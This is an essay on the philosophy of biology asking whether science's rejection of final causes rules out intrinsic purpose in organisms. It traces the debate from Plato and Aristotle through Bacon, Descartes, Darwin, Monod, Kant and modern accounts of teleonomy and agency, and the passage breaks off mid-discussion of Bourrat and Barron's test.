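# Whether modern science's rejection of final causes leaves room for intrinsic purpose

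## Intrinsic and extrinsic purpose: the terms and their ancient origins

Teleology is explanation by ends, purposes or goals. The word can also mean the existence of such ends in nature, if there are any. Explaining tools this way is uncontroversial, as when we say that a knife has a sharp edge because it is for cutting. Biologists speak in much the same way about living things when they say that hearts are for pumping blood or that animals move about to find food. But modern science developed partly by refusing to explain nature through purposes, so it is not obvious what justifies biologists in speaking this way, or whether it is more than a convenient shorthand.

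A knife has a purpose because someone made it to cut with or uses it to cut. Without makers and users, nothing about the steel would make cutting its purpose rather than, say, holding down papers. An oak also seems to have a purpose. An acorn grows into a tree of one definite kind, which sends roots into the soil and spreads leaves in the light, and all of this serves the life of the oak. Yet no one gave the oak that purpose. A forester may have planted it for timber, but it would put out leaves anyway. Either the oak has a purpose of its own or it only appears to. The question is whether science, in giving up purposes in nature, ruled out only those that a designer would have had to impose, or also any that belong to the oak itself.

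### The vocabulary

Philosophers call a knife's purpose extrinsic because a maker or user gives the knife that purpose. Knives are artefacts, things that an agent makes or adapts for a use. *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis (Nahas 2025), contrasts the knife with organisms, which appear to direct themselves towards growth, survival and reproduction through their own activity. If they do, they have intrinsic purpose, which a thing has through its own nature, organisation or activity. Immanuel Kant gave the distinction an influential modern form in 1790.

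"Final cause" is a much older term. It means that for the sake of which something exists or happens. The stock example comes from Aristotle's *Physics*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle asks why a man is walking about and answers that he is doing it to be healthy. When we say this, according to Aristotle, we think we have given the cause.

A function is what a part or trait is for, not just what it happens to do. Noses hold up spectacles, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), but nobody thinks they are for that. Functions usually come with norms, which are standards by which an outcome counts as success or failure for a system. A heart that has a hole in its wall and is too weak to keep its owner alive is failing, but a stone that pumps no blood is not failing at anything.

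A system is goal-directed if it behaves in ways that tend to bring about or maintain a certain state, using varied means and despite disturbances. A mammal, for example, keeps its temperature steady by shivering in the cold and sweating in the heat. One can accept that mammals do this and still deny that it involves any purpose. An agent is a system that pursues goals by its own activity, such as a spider building a web, though views differ on what else an agent needs. Hearts and knives have functions but no one considers them agents, so a successful account of functions may not explain agency.

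### What "intrinsic" can mean

People who argue about purpose in organisms do not always use "intrinsic" in the same sense. They may mean that the purpose arises within the thing, that the thing itself benefits when the purpose is achieved, or that the purpose depends on nothing outside the thing.

Even in ordinary cases, a purpose can meet one test for being intrinsic and fail another. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies as a result, so the stinging originates in the bee but benefits the colony. The growth of an oak's roots both originates in the oak and benefits it. But it fails the test of independence, because roots can only be for taking up water in a world that contains water.

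If intrinsic purpose required independence, hardly any biological purpose would qualify, and the requirement may come from confusing two uses of the word "intrinsic". In metaphysics, an intrinsic property is one that a thing has independently of everything else. Nahas points out that intrinsic purpose is a different notion. A critic who shows that an oak's purposes depend on soil, sunlight and ancestry has refuted the claim that they are independent, but has not yet addressed the claims about their origin or benefit.

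Later accounts of purpose meet some of these conditions but not others. If the heart is for pumping because of past natural selection, then its purpose depends on the organism's ancestors and fails the condition of independence. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature through its own workings, but it doesn't benefit from the warmth. Whether either case counts as "intrinsic" purpose depends on which condition one cares about, and that is partly a choice.

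### Plato's craftsman

The ancient Greeks considered both kinds of purpose. Plato was the first to describe the whole universe as something made for a purpose, like a knife. In his dialogue *Timaeus*, the speaker Timaeus tells how the world came to be. A divine Craftsman finds the visible world moving in a disorderly way. Because he is good and free of jealousy, he wants everything to be as much like himself as possible, so he brings order to the world, since order is better than disorder. Like any good maker, he works from a pattern. Timaeus argues that this pattern must be eternal and unchanging, because the world is the most beautiful of created things and only an eternal pattern could produce something so beautiful.

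The Craftsman's purposes explain the details of the universe. It is a sphere without eyes or ears because there is nothing outside it to see or hear. But his materials have properties he cannot change, which limit what he can achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Timaeus* (2005) gives the covering of the brain as an example. A massive covering would protect the brain best but would also dull sensation, so favoring one good means giving up some of the other.

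Readers since antiquity have disagreed about whether Plato meant the Craftsman literally. Some think the story states principles that always hold and does not describe an actual moment of creation. On either reading, according to the same encyclopedia entry, Intellect imposes order on the stuff of the universe, which is not inherently ordered. Living things are in effect artefacts, and the Craftsman orders them towards a good that lies outside them, in the eternal pattern.

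Some purposes in the *Timaeus*, however, differ from a knife's. A knife gains nothing from cutting, whereas the covering of the brain protects the person whose brain it is. The Craftsman, who lacks nothing, gains nothing from this protection. So the purpose comes from outside the creature, but the creature benefits. Showing that living things had no designer would therefore remove Plato's account of where their purposes come from, but it would leave open whether something else could explain why an organ serves its owner's good.

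### Aristotle's four causes

Aristotle, Plato's student, put the origin inside as well. He distinguishes things that exist by nature, such as animals and plants, from things that exist by art, such as beds and coats. A natural thing has within itself a source of its own changing and staying the same. A bed has such a source only because it is made of wood. Aristotle borrows an example from Antiphon, who said that if you planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, what came up would be wood and not another bed. Antiphon concluded that the real nature of a thing is its material. Aristotle uses the same example to argue for the importance of form. Human beings come from human beings, whereas beds do not come from beds, so a living thing's form is its nature even more than its matter is.

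To understand anything, on his view, is to know why it is as it is, and "why" has four kinds of answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* works through them with a bronze statue:

- The material cause is what the statue consists of, the bronze, which the sculptor melts and pours.
- The formal cause is what makes it the thing it is, here the shape that the bronze takes on.
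- The efficient cause is the source of the change. One might expect this to be the sculptor, but Aristotle names the art of bronze-casting, the knowledge that the sculptor puts to work.
- The final cause is the finished statue, for the sake of which the sculptor makes a model, prepares a mould and pours the metal.

Aristotle's odd choice of the art as the statue's efficient cause lets one say what each step is for without mentioning anyone's beliefs or desires. The encyclopedia entry uses this to answer the common charge that Aristotle attributed a mind to nature. He models natural processes on craft, but leaves out the craftsman's psychology.

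In living things, some of the four causes coincide. The mature oak that an acorn grows into is both its form and its end, and another mature oak started the process. As Aristotle puts it, a human being generates a human being. Because the parent comes first, this also helps answer the familiar worry that final causes involve backward causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one. Johnson replies to this worry in *Aristotle on Teleology* (2005) that for Aristotle causes always precede their effects, and that every explanation by ends has, in principle, a compatible explanation by origins of motion. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, Johnson holds that the worry arises only for someone who assumes that all causes are efficient causes. This seems right as a reading of Aristotle, but Aristotle still needs to explain what the end adds when all the origins of motion are already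 present.

### Why teeth do not grow by chance

In the eighth chapter of the second book of the *Physics*, Aristotle considers the objection that natural things happen by necessity and not for a purpose. His imagined opponent argues that rain does not fall in order to make the corn grow. Vapour rises, cools, turns to water and falls, and the corn grows as a result. If the same rain spoils a crop on the threshing-floor, nobody supposes that it fell for that purpose. The opponent suggests that the same may be true of teeth. Perhaps the front teeth come up sharp and the molars broad through material necessity, and their usefulness for tearing and grinding is a coincidence. On this view, animals whose parts happened to fit together survived, and the rest perished, like the man-faced offspring of oxen in the poem of Empedocles, an earlier philosopher.

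Aristotle answers that teeth, like other natural things, come about in the same way always or for the most part, and that nothing that happens by chance or coincidence does so. We call frequent rain a coincidence in summer, for example, but not in winter. Since he holds that teeth come about either by coincidence or for an end, he concludes that they come about for an end.

The argument is incomplete as it stands, because many things happen regularly through material necessity without being for anything, as eclipses seem to. The reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy strengthens the argument by changing what needs explaining. It asks why teeth regularly grow in a way that suits the animal's need to eat. An opponent who derives the growth from the material and calls the benefit a coincidence does not explain why the two match generation after generation. Aristotle's explanation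 is that the teeth grow as they do for biting and chewing, which is good for the animal. Material processes must still occur, but as conditions for achieving that end.

Meyer (1992), in *Aristotle, Teleology, and Reduction*, presents Aristotle's thesis as the strong claim that the parts of organisms develop *because of* the good ends they serve. It is essential that these ends are good. Aristotle mocks a poet for saying that a dead man had reached the end for which he was born, because death comes last but only what is best counts as an end.

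On this reading, the argument is an inference to the best explanation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states explicitly that it does not prove that final causes exist. Its strength therefore depends on how good the rival explanations are. Empedocles offered a weak one. His account explains why ill-adapted creatures disappeared, but not why the survivors' offspring keep growing the same useful teeth. Aristotle presses this point by insisting that there must first have been seed, from which a definite kind of creature comes. He never had to answer Charles Darwin, who could combine survival with inheritance.

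The chapter also has arguments that depend less on the contrast with chance. Swallows build nests and spiders spin webs without art, inquiry or deliberation, and even plants grow leaves to shade their fruit and send their roots down for nourishment. Aristotle also treats mistakes as evidence of purpose. When a doctor pours out the wrong dose, we call it a mistake because the doctor was trying to achieve something. Aristotle treats deformed animals in the same way, as failed efforts towards an end, so he already connects purposes with norms.

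Aristotle then answers the objection that there can be no purpose where nobody deliberates. "Art does not deliberate," he replies. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would turn into ships by nature. He adds that the best picture of nature is a doctor doctoring himself. The picture is imperfect by his own account, since earlier in the same book he says that a doctor who heals himself is only by coincidence both healer and patient. An oak, by contrast, grows oak leaves because it is an oak. But the picture does convey that the source of a change and the thing that changes can be the same, an idea that modern Aristotelians have tried to revive.

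### Whose good?

Scholars agree that for Aristotle an oak's ends include its own good, but they disagree about whether it also serves some further end. Johnson thinks it does not. The review of *Aristotle on Teleology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as saying that Aristotle's explanations refer to the good of specific kinds of thing and not to "some other overarching cosmic good". As Wians (2007) summarises the view, oaks aim only at being oaks and producing more oaks, and serve nothing higher. Animals have parts that suit their surroundings, but Aristotle does not claim that the surroundings exist to suit the animals.

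David Sedley instead reads Aristotle as holding that nature forms a hierarchy with human beings at the top, and Knoll (2022) defends that reading in *Teleology in Aristotle's Practical Philosophy*. Its best evidence is a passage in the *Politics* where Aristotle writes that plants are for the sake of animals and animals for the sake of humans. The passage is difficult for every interpretation, because an inner source of change can explain why grass grows but, as the paper *Teleology across natures* observes, cannot by itself explain why grass should further a cow's goals. Sedley and Mohan Matthen explain this by giving the universe a nature of its own.

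Rain is also a difficult case, because Aristotle uses frequent winter rain as his example of something that is not a coincidence. He holds that such things are either coincidental or for something, so the rain ought to be for something, and the only apparent candidate is the corn. Olesiak (2015), in *Necessity and the physicalist account in Aristotle's Physics*, avoids this conclusion by arguing that rainfall has no proper nature and so cannot be evidence for or against natural ends. Scharle, in *Man from man but not bed from bed*, reports that most scholars confine natural teleology to plants and animals, and include elements such as water at most for their part in living processes. Some of these scholars, however, extend it up the scale from lower things to higher.

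The examples in the *Physics* favour Johnson, since the leaves, roots, webs and nests all serve the creature that produces them or its offspring, but the line in the *Politics* is hard to reconcile with his reading. The dispute has limited bearing on the question about science, because even if Sedley is right, grass has two ends, its own flourishing and the feeding of cattle, and only the second requires a purposeful order of the whole world. Rejecting that order, and Plato's Craftsman with it, would not by itself give us a reason to deny that grass grows for its own good.

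## What modern science rejected when it rejected final causes

Bacon, Descartes and Boyle all went on believing in a divine planner, but they gave up Aristotle's idea that an oak has a nature of its own, which includes an end. Darwin did not show that biology could do without the planner until two centuries later. The texts therefore do not support the familiar account that seventeenth-century philosophers gave up a divine planner and a cosmic order but never disputed the ends that belong to living things themselves.

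### Bacon on where final causes belong

The English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon, in *The advancement of learning* (1605), divides the study of causes in nature into "physic", which deals with material and efficient causes, and "metaphysic", which deals with formal and final ones. He complains that earlier writers put final causes in physic. He does not object to saying, as metaphysic, that eyelashes are a hedge around the sight, or that tree leaves protect the fruit (an example Aristotle had used). But he thinks people who offer such remarks as physic are satisfied too early and stop looking for whatever makes hair and leaves grow. He compares these explanations to remoras, fish that supposedly slowed ships by clinging to them.

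Bacon also suggests physical causes that people should have looked for. He thinks hair grows around the moist openings of the body, and hides are firm because pores contract where the body meets foreign things. These explanations are poor by modern standards, but someone could check them. He adds that the physical causes and the purposes are both "true and compatible", since a purpose is an intention and a physical cause explains only a consequence.

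In the expanded Latin version of 1623, he makes his best-known remark on the subject, calling the inquiry into final causes barren, like a virgin consecrated to God. He is discussing what each branch of knowledge enables people to make. Knowing efficient causes helps them build machines, whereas knowing what eyelashes are for does not. He is objecting that the inquiry has no practical use, but a purpose could be real even if knowing about it didn't help an engineer.

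Bacon's word "intention" matters more for the question of intrinsic purpose, because if a final cause declares an intention, someone must have that intention. In the Latin version, he blames Aristotle more than Plato because Aristotle left out God, the source of final causes, and put nature in God's place. So Bacon thought intrinsic teleology was worse than teleology that comes from God.

### Descartes and Spinoza

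René Descartes argued in his *Meditations* (1641) that the search for ends is useless in physics, because God's nature is immense and incomprehensible and it would be rash to suppose that we can discover God's ends. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he advised us to treat God as the efficient cause of things and work out the effects from that. His argument against seeking ends assumes that the ends of natural things are God's ends, and it concludes only that we cannot know them. Someone who thinks that an oak's roots serve the oak is not claiming to know God's ends.

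Descartes had another argument, which does count against intrinsic purpose in bodies. In the Sixth Meditation he says that a badly made clock obeys the laws of nature just as exactly as a good one. We call it faulty because we compare it with what its maker wanted. He then considers a patient with dropsy, whose throat is dry even though drinking will do harm. Descartes argues that if we consider the body only as a machine, nothing in it has gone wrong, and to call its nature corrupt is to apply a label from outside. He makes an exception for the whole human being, a mind united with a body, whose thirst really is an error. But on his view bodies by themselves have no norms, so Aristotle could not use deformed animals as evidence of purpose. Detlefsen, who examines this passage closely, notes that the word "teleology" did not yet exist; Christian Wolff coined it in 1728.

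The clock argument works well against anyone who hopes to find norms in the laws of motion, but less well against someone who looks for them in what organisms do. A clock is not harmed by running slow, but a patient with dropsy may die, and it is not obvious that this difference depends on our comparisons.

Baruch Spinoza, in *Ethics* (1677), went further than Descartes's claim that we cannot know God's ends and denied that God has any. He argues that people believe otherwise because they are used to preparing means for their own ends. When they find useful things that they did not make, they infer that some ruler of nature prepared those things for them. Spinoza holds instead that everything follows by necessity, that nature has no goal, and that final causes are human inventions. He adds that belief in final causes turns nature upside down by treating causes as effects and effects as causes.

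Spinoza's account of how people came to believe in final causes fits clouds that water our fields much better than it fits roots that feed an oak, because the roots are useful to the oak and not especially to us. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) identify his objection that final causes turn nature upside down with the charge of backward causation, which has done much to discredit teleology since. Aristotle has a reply to that charge, but Spinoza's appeal to necessity is harder for him to answer, since if prior causes already settle every event, an end seems to have no role left. Later in the same book, Spinoza says that each thing strives to persevere in its being, and scholars still argue about whether this reintroduces purpose.

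### Boyle's defence and the loss of forms

Robert Boyle, the chemist, thought that mechanical explanations leave plenty of room for teleological ones, and his best example was William Harvey's discovery of the circulation of the blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of Harvey's contemporaries, including Descartes, took his work as a break with Aristotle. Harvey established how the heart moves without claiming to know the final cause of circulation, and he compared the swelling of an artery to the inflation of a glove. But in his *Disquisition about the Final Causes of Natural Things* (1688), Boyle recalls asking Harvey what had first made him think of circulation. Harvey said it was the valves in the veins, which let blood pass towards the heart but not away from it. He could not believthat nature had placed so many valves there without a design. If Boyle remembered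 this correctly, asking what the valves were for led to a major discovery in physiology, and Bacon was wrong to call such questions barren.

But the purposes Boyle defended were God's. He compared the world to an elaborate clock, and in another book he attacked the habit of treating nature as a wise agent that does nothing in vain. So the leading defender of final causes among the period's experimental scientists defended extrinsic purpose and rejected something close to intrinsic purpose.

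Bacon had already attacked the basis for intrinsic ends. Aristotle identified an oak's end with its form, so an oak has an end of its own only if there is a form of an oak. Bacon says that to inquire into the form of a lion, an oak or gold is "a vain pursuit". He thought we should study the forms of simple qualities such as heat, cold, density and colour, which are few, like the letters of an alphabet, and make up everything else. An oak would then be a combination of these qualities, with no further nature belonging to the whole that could direct its growth. Descartes and Boyle went further and explained most such qualities by the size, shape and motion of particles.

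The rejection of final causes therefore included inner forms as well as external design, and many early moderns rejected the forms while still believing in a designer. If there are no Aristotelian forms, we lose Aristotle's reason for thinking that oaks have ends. There may be another reason, but anyone who now believes in intrinsic purpose has to say what takes the place of the form.

### Darwin's answer to Paley

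Without forms to explain why organisms are suited to their needs, people appealed to a designer. William Paley gave the most influential version of this argument in *Natural Theology* (1802). He argued that if we found a watch on a heath, we would see that its parts work together to tell the time and infer that someone had made it. An eye is at least as well arranged for seeing, so we should infer that it had a maker too. Like Aristotle's argument about teeth, Paley's depends on the lack of a good rival explanation.

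Charles Darwin supplied the rival explanation in 1859. The members of a species vary, and offspring tend to inherit their parents' traits. More are born than can survive, and those whose traits help them survive and breed leave more descendants. Over many generations small advantages accumulate, until the result looks as if someone had planned it. Darwin's account also includes inheritance, which Empedocles' account of teeth lacked.

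Darwin showed that adaptation is poor evidence for a designer, though he did not prove that there is none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most scholars agree that he removed from biology any need for purposes imposed from outside, but they agree on little else. The biologist Michael Ghiselin credits him with eliminating teleology, but Darwin himself used the language of final causes throughout his life, and his contemporaries already disagreed about whether natural selection had abolished teleology or revived it.

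Darwin's explanation also takes reproduction for granted, since selection can only operate on things that multiply. Deacon and García-Valdecasas stress that organisms have to produce copies through metabolic work, against the general tendency of organised matter to fall apart. Darwin can explain why moles have broad front feet and bats have wings, given that there are creatures that feed and breed. His theory does not obviously settle whether feeding and breeding are themselves directed at an end.

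### Monod's postulate and Mayr's list

Twentieth-century biologists were often stricter about purpose than Darwin, at least in their official statements. Jacques Monod, a French molecular biologist, wrote in *Chance and Necessity* (1970) that the scientific method rests on a postulate of objectivity. Under this postulate, nature as science studies it has no aims or projects, and scientists may not explain anything by assuming that it does. Yet a few pages later he writes that being "endowed with a project or purpose" is one of the most fundamental characteristics of all living things. Okasha (2022) quotes this passage in *Goal Attributions in Biology* as typical of the period. Monod himself called the conflict an apparent contradiction.

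Monod's solution is to argue that living things copied themselves very faithfully before they had purposes. Chance mutations then altered what organisms copied, and selection kept the alterations that helped. Organisms came to have projects, mainly to pass on their own organisation, without anything in nature having aimed at this. Philosophers who instead use purpose to explain faithful copying or evolution break the postulate.

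This solution works only if we read the postulate as a claim about how purposeful things arise. If it meant that nothing in nature has a purpose, organisms would be counterexamples. Monod assumes that organisms have projects when he explains where those projects came from.

In 1988, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave four reasons why biologists distrust teleology. They suspect that it relies on a special life-force, requires backward causation, is incompatible with mechanistic explanation, and attributes minds to things that have none. The third objection depends on the first two, so it would not apply to a teleology that avoids both. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff later mentioned another complaint, that claims about purpose are untestable, which seems plainly too strong. Gazelles that notice a predator often leap high with stiff legs, and biologists have compared rival hypotheses about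 what the leaping is for, as they compare other hypotheses.

In the same year, Mayr himself wrote that goal-directed behaviour is extremely widespread in living things, and gave migration, courtship and getting food as examples.

### Seven claims in one

Monod and Mayr could reject teleology and also believe in goals because "science has rejected final causes" can mean several different things:

- No designer made organisms for a purpose.
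- Evolution has no goal.
- Later events do not cause earlier ones.
- Living things contain no vital force.
- The laws of physics mention no goals.
- We should not ascribe minds to mindless things.
- Once we know the physical causes, nothing is left for purposes to explain.

Someone who denies intrinsic purpose usually accepts all seven. The question is whether any of them entails the denial.

We can infer that organisms lack purposes from their lack of a designer only if all purposes come from designers or users. Bacon assumed something like this when he said that a final cause declares an intention. But whether a thing can have a purpose that nobody gave it is the question in dispute, so we cannot assume the answer.

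As far as anyone knows, evolution has no goal. People confuse this claim, more than any other, with the claim that organisms have no purposes. Okasha separates the two by distinguishing a process from its products. Natural selection does not aim at anything, but the animals it produces may. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for end-directed organisation in living things, partly to keep these two ideas apart. The inference from process to product also fails for traits such as sight, since evolution cannot see but has produced animals that can. Humans evolved and undoubtedly have goals, so a process without goals can produce creatures with them. This shows only that goals in organisms are possible. Okasha himself questions whether biologists who attribute goals to organisms are stating objective facts.

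Backward causation is easy to give up, because a believer in goals doesn't need it. Consider a salmon swimming towards the stream where it hatched. If a bear catches it on the way, it was still trying to reach the stream, but it never arrives, so its arrival can't have caused anything. Whatever makes the stream its goal must already exist while it swims. Mayr says that this is a program, mostly written in the DNA, which exists before the behaviour begins. Okasha finds the notion of a genetic program questionable, but any earlier state of the fish that explains its persistence would also answer the charge of backward causation.

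Into the twentieth century, some biologists and philosophers, including Hans Driesch and Henri Bergson, appealed to vital forces because they held that physical processes alone could not produce the organisation of living things. Monod's own research counts strongly against this view. When *Escherichia coli* bacteria grow without lactose or related sugars, they make the proteins for handling those sugars at a rate of about one molecule every five generations. After an experimenter adds a suitable sugar, the rate rises a thousandfold within about two minutes. This looks like a response to an opportunity, and its explanation is chemical. A repressor protein sits on the DNA and blocks the copying of the relevant genes. When the sugar binds to the repressor, the repressor comes off the DNA and copying begins.

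The chemical explanation requires no vital force. But a vital force would have been just another efficient cause, and believers in intrinsic purpose need not think of purposes as efficient causes. One can accept the whole chemical explanation and still think that the bacterium makes the proteins in order to feed.

Goals do not appear in the laws of modern physics, whereas in Aristotle's physics earth, air, fire and water tend towards their natural places. But teeth and hearts do not appear in the laws either, and they exist. A thing can be wholly subject to physical law and still have features that do not appear in the laws. So the absence of goals from the laws would rule out purposes only if nothing existed beyond what appears in them.

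The American philosopher Thomas Nagel denies the claim itself. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) he argues that physics and natural selection do not adequately explain how consciousness, reason and value came to exist. He does not want to appeal to God, so he suggests that there may be teleological laws of nature besides the familiar ones. Such laws could operate only if the familiar laws left more than one future open. They would make some of these futures more likely because those futures lead toward certain outcomes, such as life and minds. The laws would not require a designer or a future event that acts on the present.

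The evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr replied in a review that such laws may be possible but that there is no evidence for them, whereas the evidence for natural selection is overwhelming. The history of life does not look like a movement towards minds, since bacteria, fungi and plants are doing very well without them. This seems to me a sufficient reason not to believe in Nagel's laws at present, though not a proof that there are none. Even if the laws existed, they would not help much with intrinsic purpose. A tendency towards minds in the universe would not show that an oak's roots are for the good of the oak, and the roots could be for its good even if the universe had no direction.

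The ban on ascribing minds to mindless things rules out some ways of understanding purpose. Oaks do not want water, so if every purpose had to be somebody's desire or plan, oaks would have none of their own. Most philosophers who now defend purposes in biology therefore try to explain them without referring to minds. The ban does not rule out such explanations, though they may fail for other reasons. Nor does it apply to animals that do have minds. Mayr thought that many mammals and birds represent their goals and act to achieve them, and that this is different from what a developing embryo does.

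### The claim that needs its own argument

The remaining claim is that purposes have nothing left to explain once we know the physical causes. If true, it would come close to ruling out intrinsic purpose. A purpose could still exist without explaining anything, but Aristotle argued for natural ends on the grounds that they explain something, so his argument would fail.

None of the other six claims entails this one. Someone can give up designers, vital forces and all the rest and still think that "in order to feed" explains something about the bacterium. The success of molecular biology doesn't entail it either, since both sides accept the account of the repressor and the sugar. They dispute whether that account leaves anything out. It might leave out why bacteria have this kind of switch, or what makes some of the switch's responses mistakes. Certain sugars that the bacterium cannot digest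 also set off the switch, and the cell then makes proteins that bring it no food. Every molecule involved still follows the laws of chemistry, just as the wheels in Descartes's faulty clock follow the laws of mechanics. Descartes would say that any mistake here exists only in our comparison of this bacterium with others. To show that he is wrong, a defender of intrinsic purpose has to find a standard for mistakes that belongs to the bacterium itself.

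## The view that purpose is only a way of describing organisms

Perhaps no standard for mistakes belongs to the bacterium itself. Biologists find it useful to say that a bacterium makes proteins in order to feed, and on this view the purpose is only a useful way of speaking. People who hold this view can still accept talk of purpose in biology. Immanuel Kant, who gave the view its most careful early statement, thought that we could not study organisms without such talk.

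### Kant's tree and the watch

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant imagines someone who finds a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of an apparently deserted island. The finder will not believe that wind and waves made it, and will conclude that somebody else has been there. The hexagon is the product of a purpose, but it is not a natural purpose, which Kant says in section 64 must be "cause and effect of itself".

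The idea that a thing can be both cause and effect of itself sounds impossible, so Kant explains it with a tree. A tree produces other trees of the same kind, so the species produces itself. An individual tree also produces itself as it grows, because it turns the matter it absorbs into its own kind of wood and leaves. Finally, the tree's parts depend on one another for survival. The tree makes the leaves that keep it alive, and it will die if it repeatedly loses them. Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, call these three features reproduction, growth and collective self-maintenance. Together they distinguish organisms from artefacts.

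Section 65 draws two requirements from the example. First, the parts of the thing must depend on the whole for their existence and form. A watch meets this requirement, since nobody would have cut gears to those sizes without a watch in mind. Second, the parts must produce one another and in doing so make up and maintain the whole. A watch does not meet this requirement, because one wheel turns another but does not make it, and a watch neither repairs itself nor produces more watches. In an organism, every part is both a means and an end. An oak's roots supply its leaves with water, and its leaves supply its roots with sugar.

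The account so far involves no designer. The roots are for the leaves, and the leaves for the roots, because of what they do for each other. This looks like a candidate to replace Aristotle's forms, but Kant denied that we can know that anything in nature fits this description.

### Why Kant thought we could not know

Kant recognised two kinds of cause. In efficient causation, matter moves other matter without being directed towards any result. In causation by ends, someone has an idea of a whole and makes the parts to fit it, as a watchmaker does. Organisms seem to fit neither kind. Kant thought that mechanism could have arranged the matter of a bird in a thousand other ways, so he could not believe that mechanism alone had produced this arrangement. An idea that preceded the organism would have to be God's, and Kant did not allow natural science to appeal to God. He therefore concluded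 that the self-organisation of living things is "not analogous with any causality that we know".

Kant concluded that we must judge organisms as if an idea of the whole had guided their formation. He called this a regulative principle, meaning a rule for directing inquiry and not a claim about what the object is like. An anatomist who follows it will ask what a newly discovered valve is for, as Harvey did, and then look for how it works, but the principle does not permit her to count the valve's purpose among its causes.

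Kant used the same idea to remove an apparent contradiction. As Cuciniello (2026) sets it out in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, one maxim is to judge all material things as products of mechanical laws, and another is that some of them cannot be judged that way. One of these would have to be false if they were claims about the world, but they are compatible as instructions to an investigator, because she can pursue mechanical explanation as far as possible and still use purposes to guide her search. Kant did not expect mechanical explanation to succeed completely, and he thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who would explain even a blade of grass by laws that no design had ordered.

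Kant's argument has a weak point. According to Gambarotto and Nahas, he took his definition of purpose from Christian Wolff and Alexander Baumgarten, who treated every purpose as somebody's intention. So although he described a kind of purpose that comes from no designer, he concluded that we can't know of any examples because the only purposes we understand are those of designers. Bacon had made the same assumption, but Kant's own description of the tree gives us a reason to doubt it.

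### Two ways of taking up Kant

Most philosophers of biology, according to Gambarotto and Nahas, follow the part of Kant's thought that treats purposes as a tool for finding mechanisms. Many also agree with the biologist Ernst Haeckel that Darwin was the "Newton of the blade of grass". Natural selection explains mechanically why organisms look designed, so biologists can keep the language of purpose as a manner of speaking. This explains well why a bird's parts suit it for flight, but it answers the questions raised by the tree less well, since natural selection depends on organisms already growing and reproducing.

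On the rival reading, we should give up Kant's equation of purpose with intention but keep his account of the tree. Friedrich Schelling argued in 1797 that organisms appear purposive because they are, and Hegel counted the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic purposiveness among Kant's great services to philosophy. Gambarotto and Nahas want biologists to take this reading more seriously, but they admit that nobody has settled how to turn it into an acceptable scientific theory. Several modern theories of self-maintaining organisation are attempts to do so.

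The philosopher Thomas Teufel thinks that all such attempts must fail. As Cuciniello reports the argument, Teufel assumes that a whole is nothing more than its parts at a given time. An oak's parts are always changing, so strictly speaking last year's oak and this year's are different wholes. If last year's oak shaped this year's leaves, then one thing affected another, later thing, which is ordinary mechanism. If instead a single whole is both the cause and the effect of its parts, then it causes itself, which is a form of backward causation. Avoiding both results would require explaining how an oak can remain the same thing while its parts come and go, and Teufel considers this hopeless.

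But Teufel's assumption that a whole is only its present parts implies that a tree does not remain the same tree as it grows. A forester who measures a tree every year takes it to be the same one, and it is hard to see how anyone could study growth otherwise. Most people will be more confident that it is the same tree than that Teufel's assumption is true. His argument still shows that people who want to make Kant's natural purposes part of science need an account of what makes an organism one thing over time.

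### Teleonomy, programs and artefacts

Twentieth-century biologists who wanted to keep purposive language without its metaphysics often used Colin Pittendrigh's word "teleonomy". In 1958 he complained that biologists had been willing to say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay its eggs, because they thought the second statement committed them to final causes. Pittendrigh thought that it only described how the turtle's behaviour is organised, and that a new word would make this clear. When a turtle crosses the beach, digs above the tideline, lays and returns to the sea, "to lay its eggs" describes how these steps fit together without explaining what makes the turtle take them.

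In 1974 Ernst Mayr defined teleonomic processes as those that owe their goal-directedness to a program, by which he meant mainly the one in the DNA. Natural selection shapes this program over many generations, and each organism's cells carry it out as the organism develops and behaves. Mayr announced that biology had solved the problem of teleology with this account. The position still has supporters, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes it as one side in the current argument about whether living things are agents.

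Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, emphasized that biologists treat organisms as designed because they seem designed. In 1981 he wrote, "The artifact model is the key to biological teleology." A palaeontologist who wonders about the plates along the back of a *Stegosaurus* can ask what an engineer would have put them there to do. If the answer is that they shed heat, she can check whether they have the right shape and blood supply. The analogy suggests hypotheses that she can test without believing that an engineer designed the animal.

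Daniel Dennett generalised the idea into three stances that we can take towards anything whose behaviour we want to predict. Someone playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move from the state of its circuits, which is the physical stance, or from what the program's designers built it to do, which is the design stance. She could also assume that it wants to win, work out the best move, and expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance, and against a good program it is usually the only practical one. For Dennett, we are entitled to speak of goals when doing so helps us predict and explain, without first having to discover a purpose inside the machine.

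Kant would have accepted only part of this view. He thought we cannot avoid judging organisms in terms of purposes, whereas Dennett and most biologists think the language of purpose is optional and that someone with enough time and computing power could do without it.

### Bourrat and Barron's test

In 2020 Dennett and the biologist Michael Levin published an essay urging biologists to treat cells and tissues as agents with goals. In reply, Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, distinguish two questions that they think such proposals confuse. One is whether a thing is a candidate for having goals, and the other is whether mentioning goals helps explain it.

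They answer the first by imagining the thing moved to a random place elsewhere in its normal environment. If it can keep itself going and reproduce there, using whatever resources it finds, it is a candidate. If it can do so only when someone fits it back into a particular position, it is part of a larger machine, which may be the candidate instead.

A human gene fails this test. The cell starts copying DNA only at special sites, and a gene on its own generally has none, so the cell would not copy a gene that had come loose in the nucleus. Outside the nucleus, nothing would repair the gene, and the cell might destroy it as foreign. A whole chromosome does slightly better because it contains some of these sites. The cell could copy it if it were back in the nucleus, but not elsewhere.

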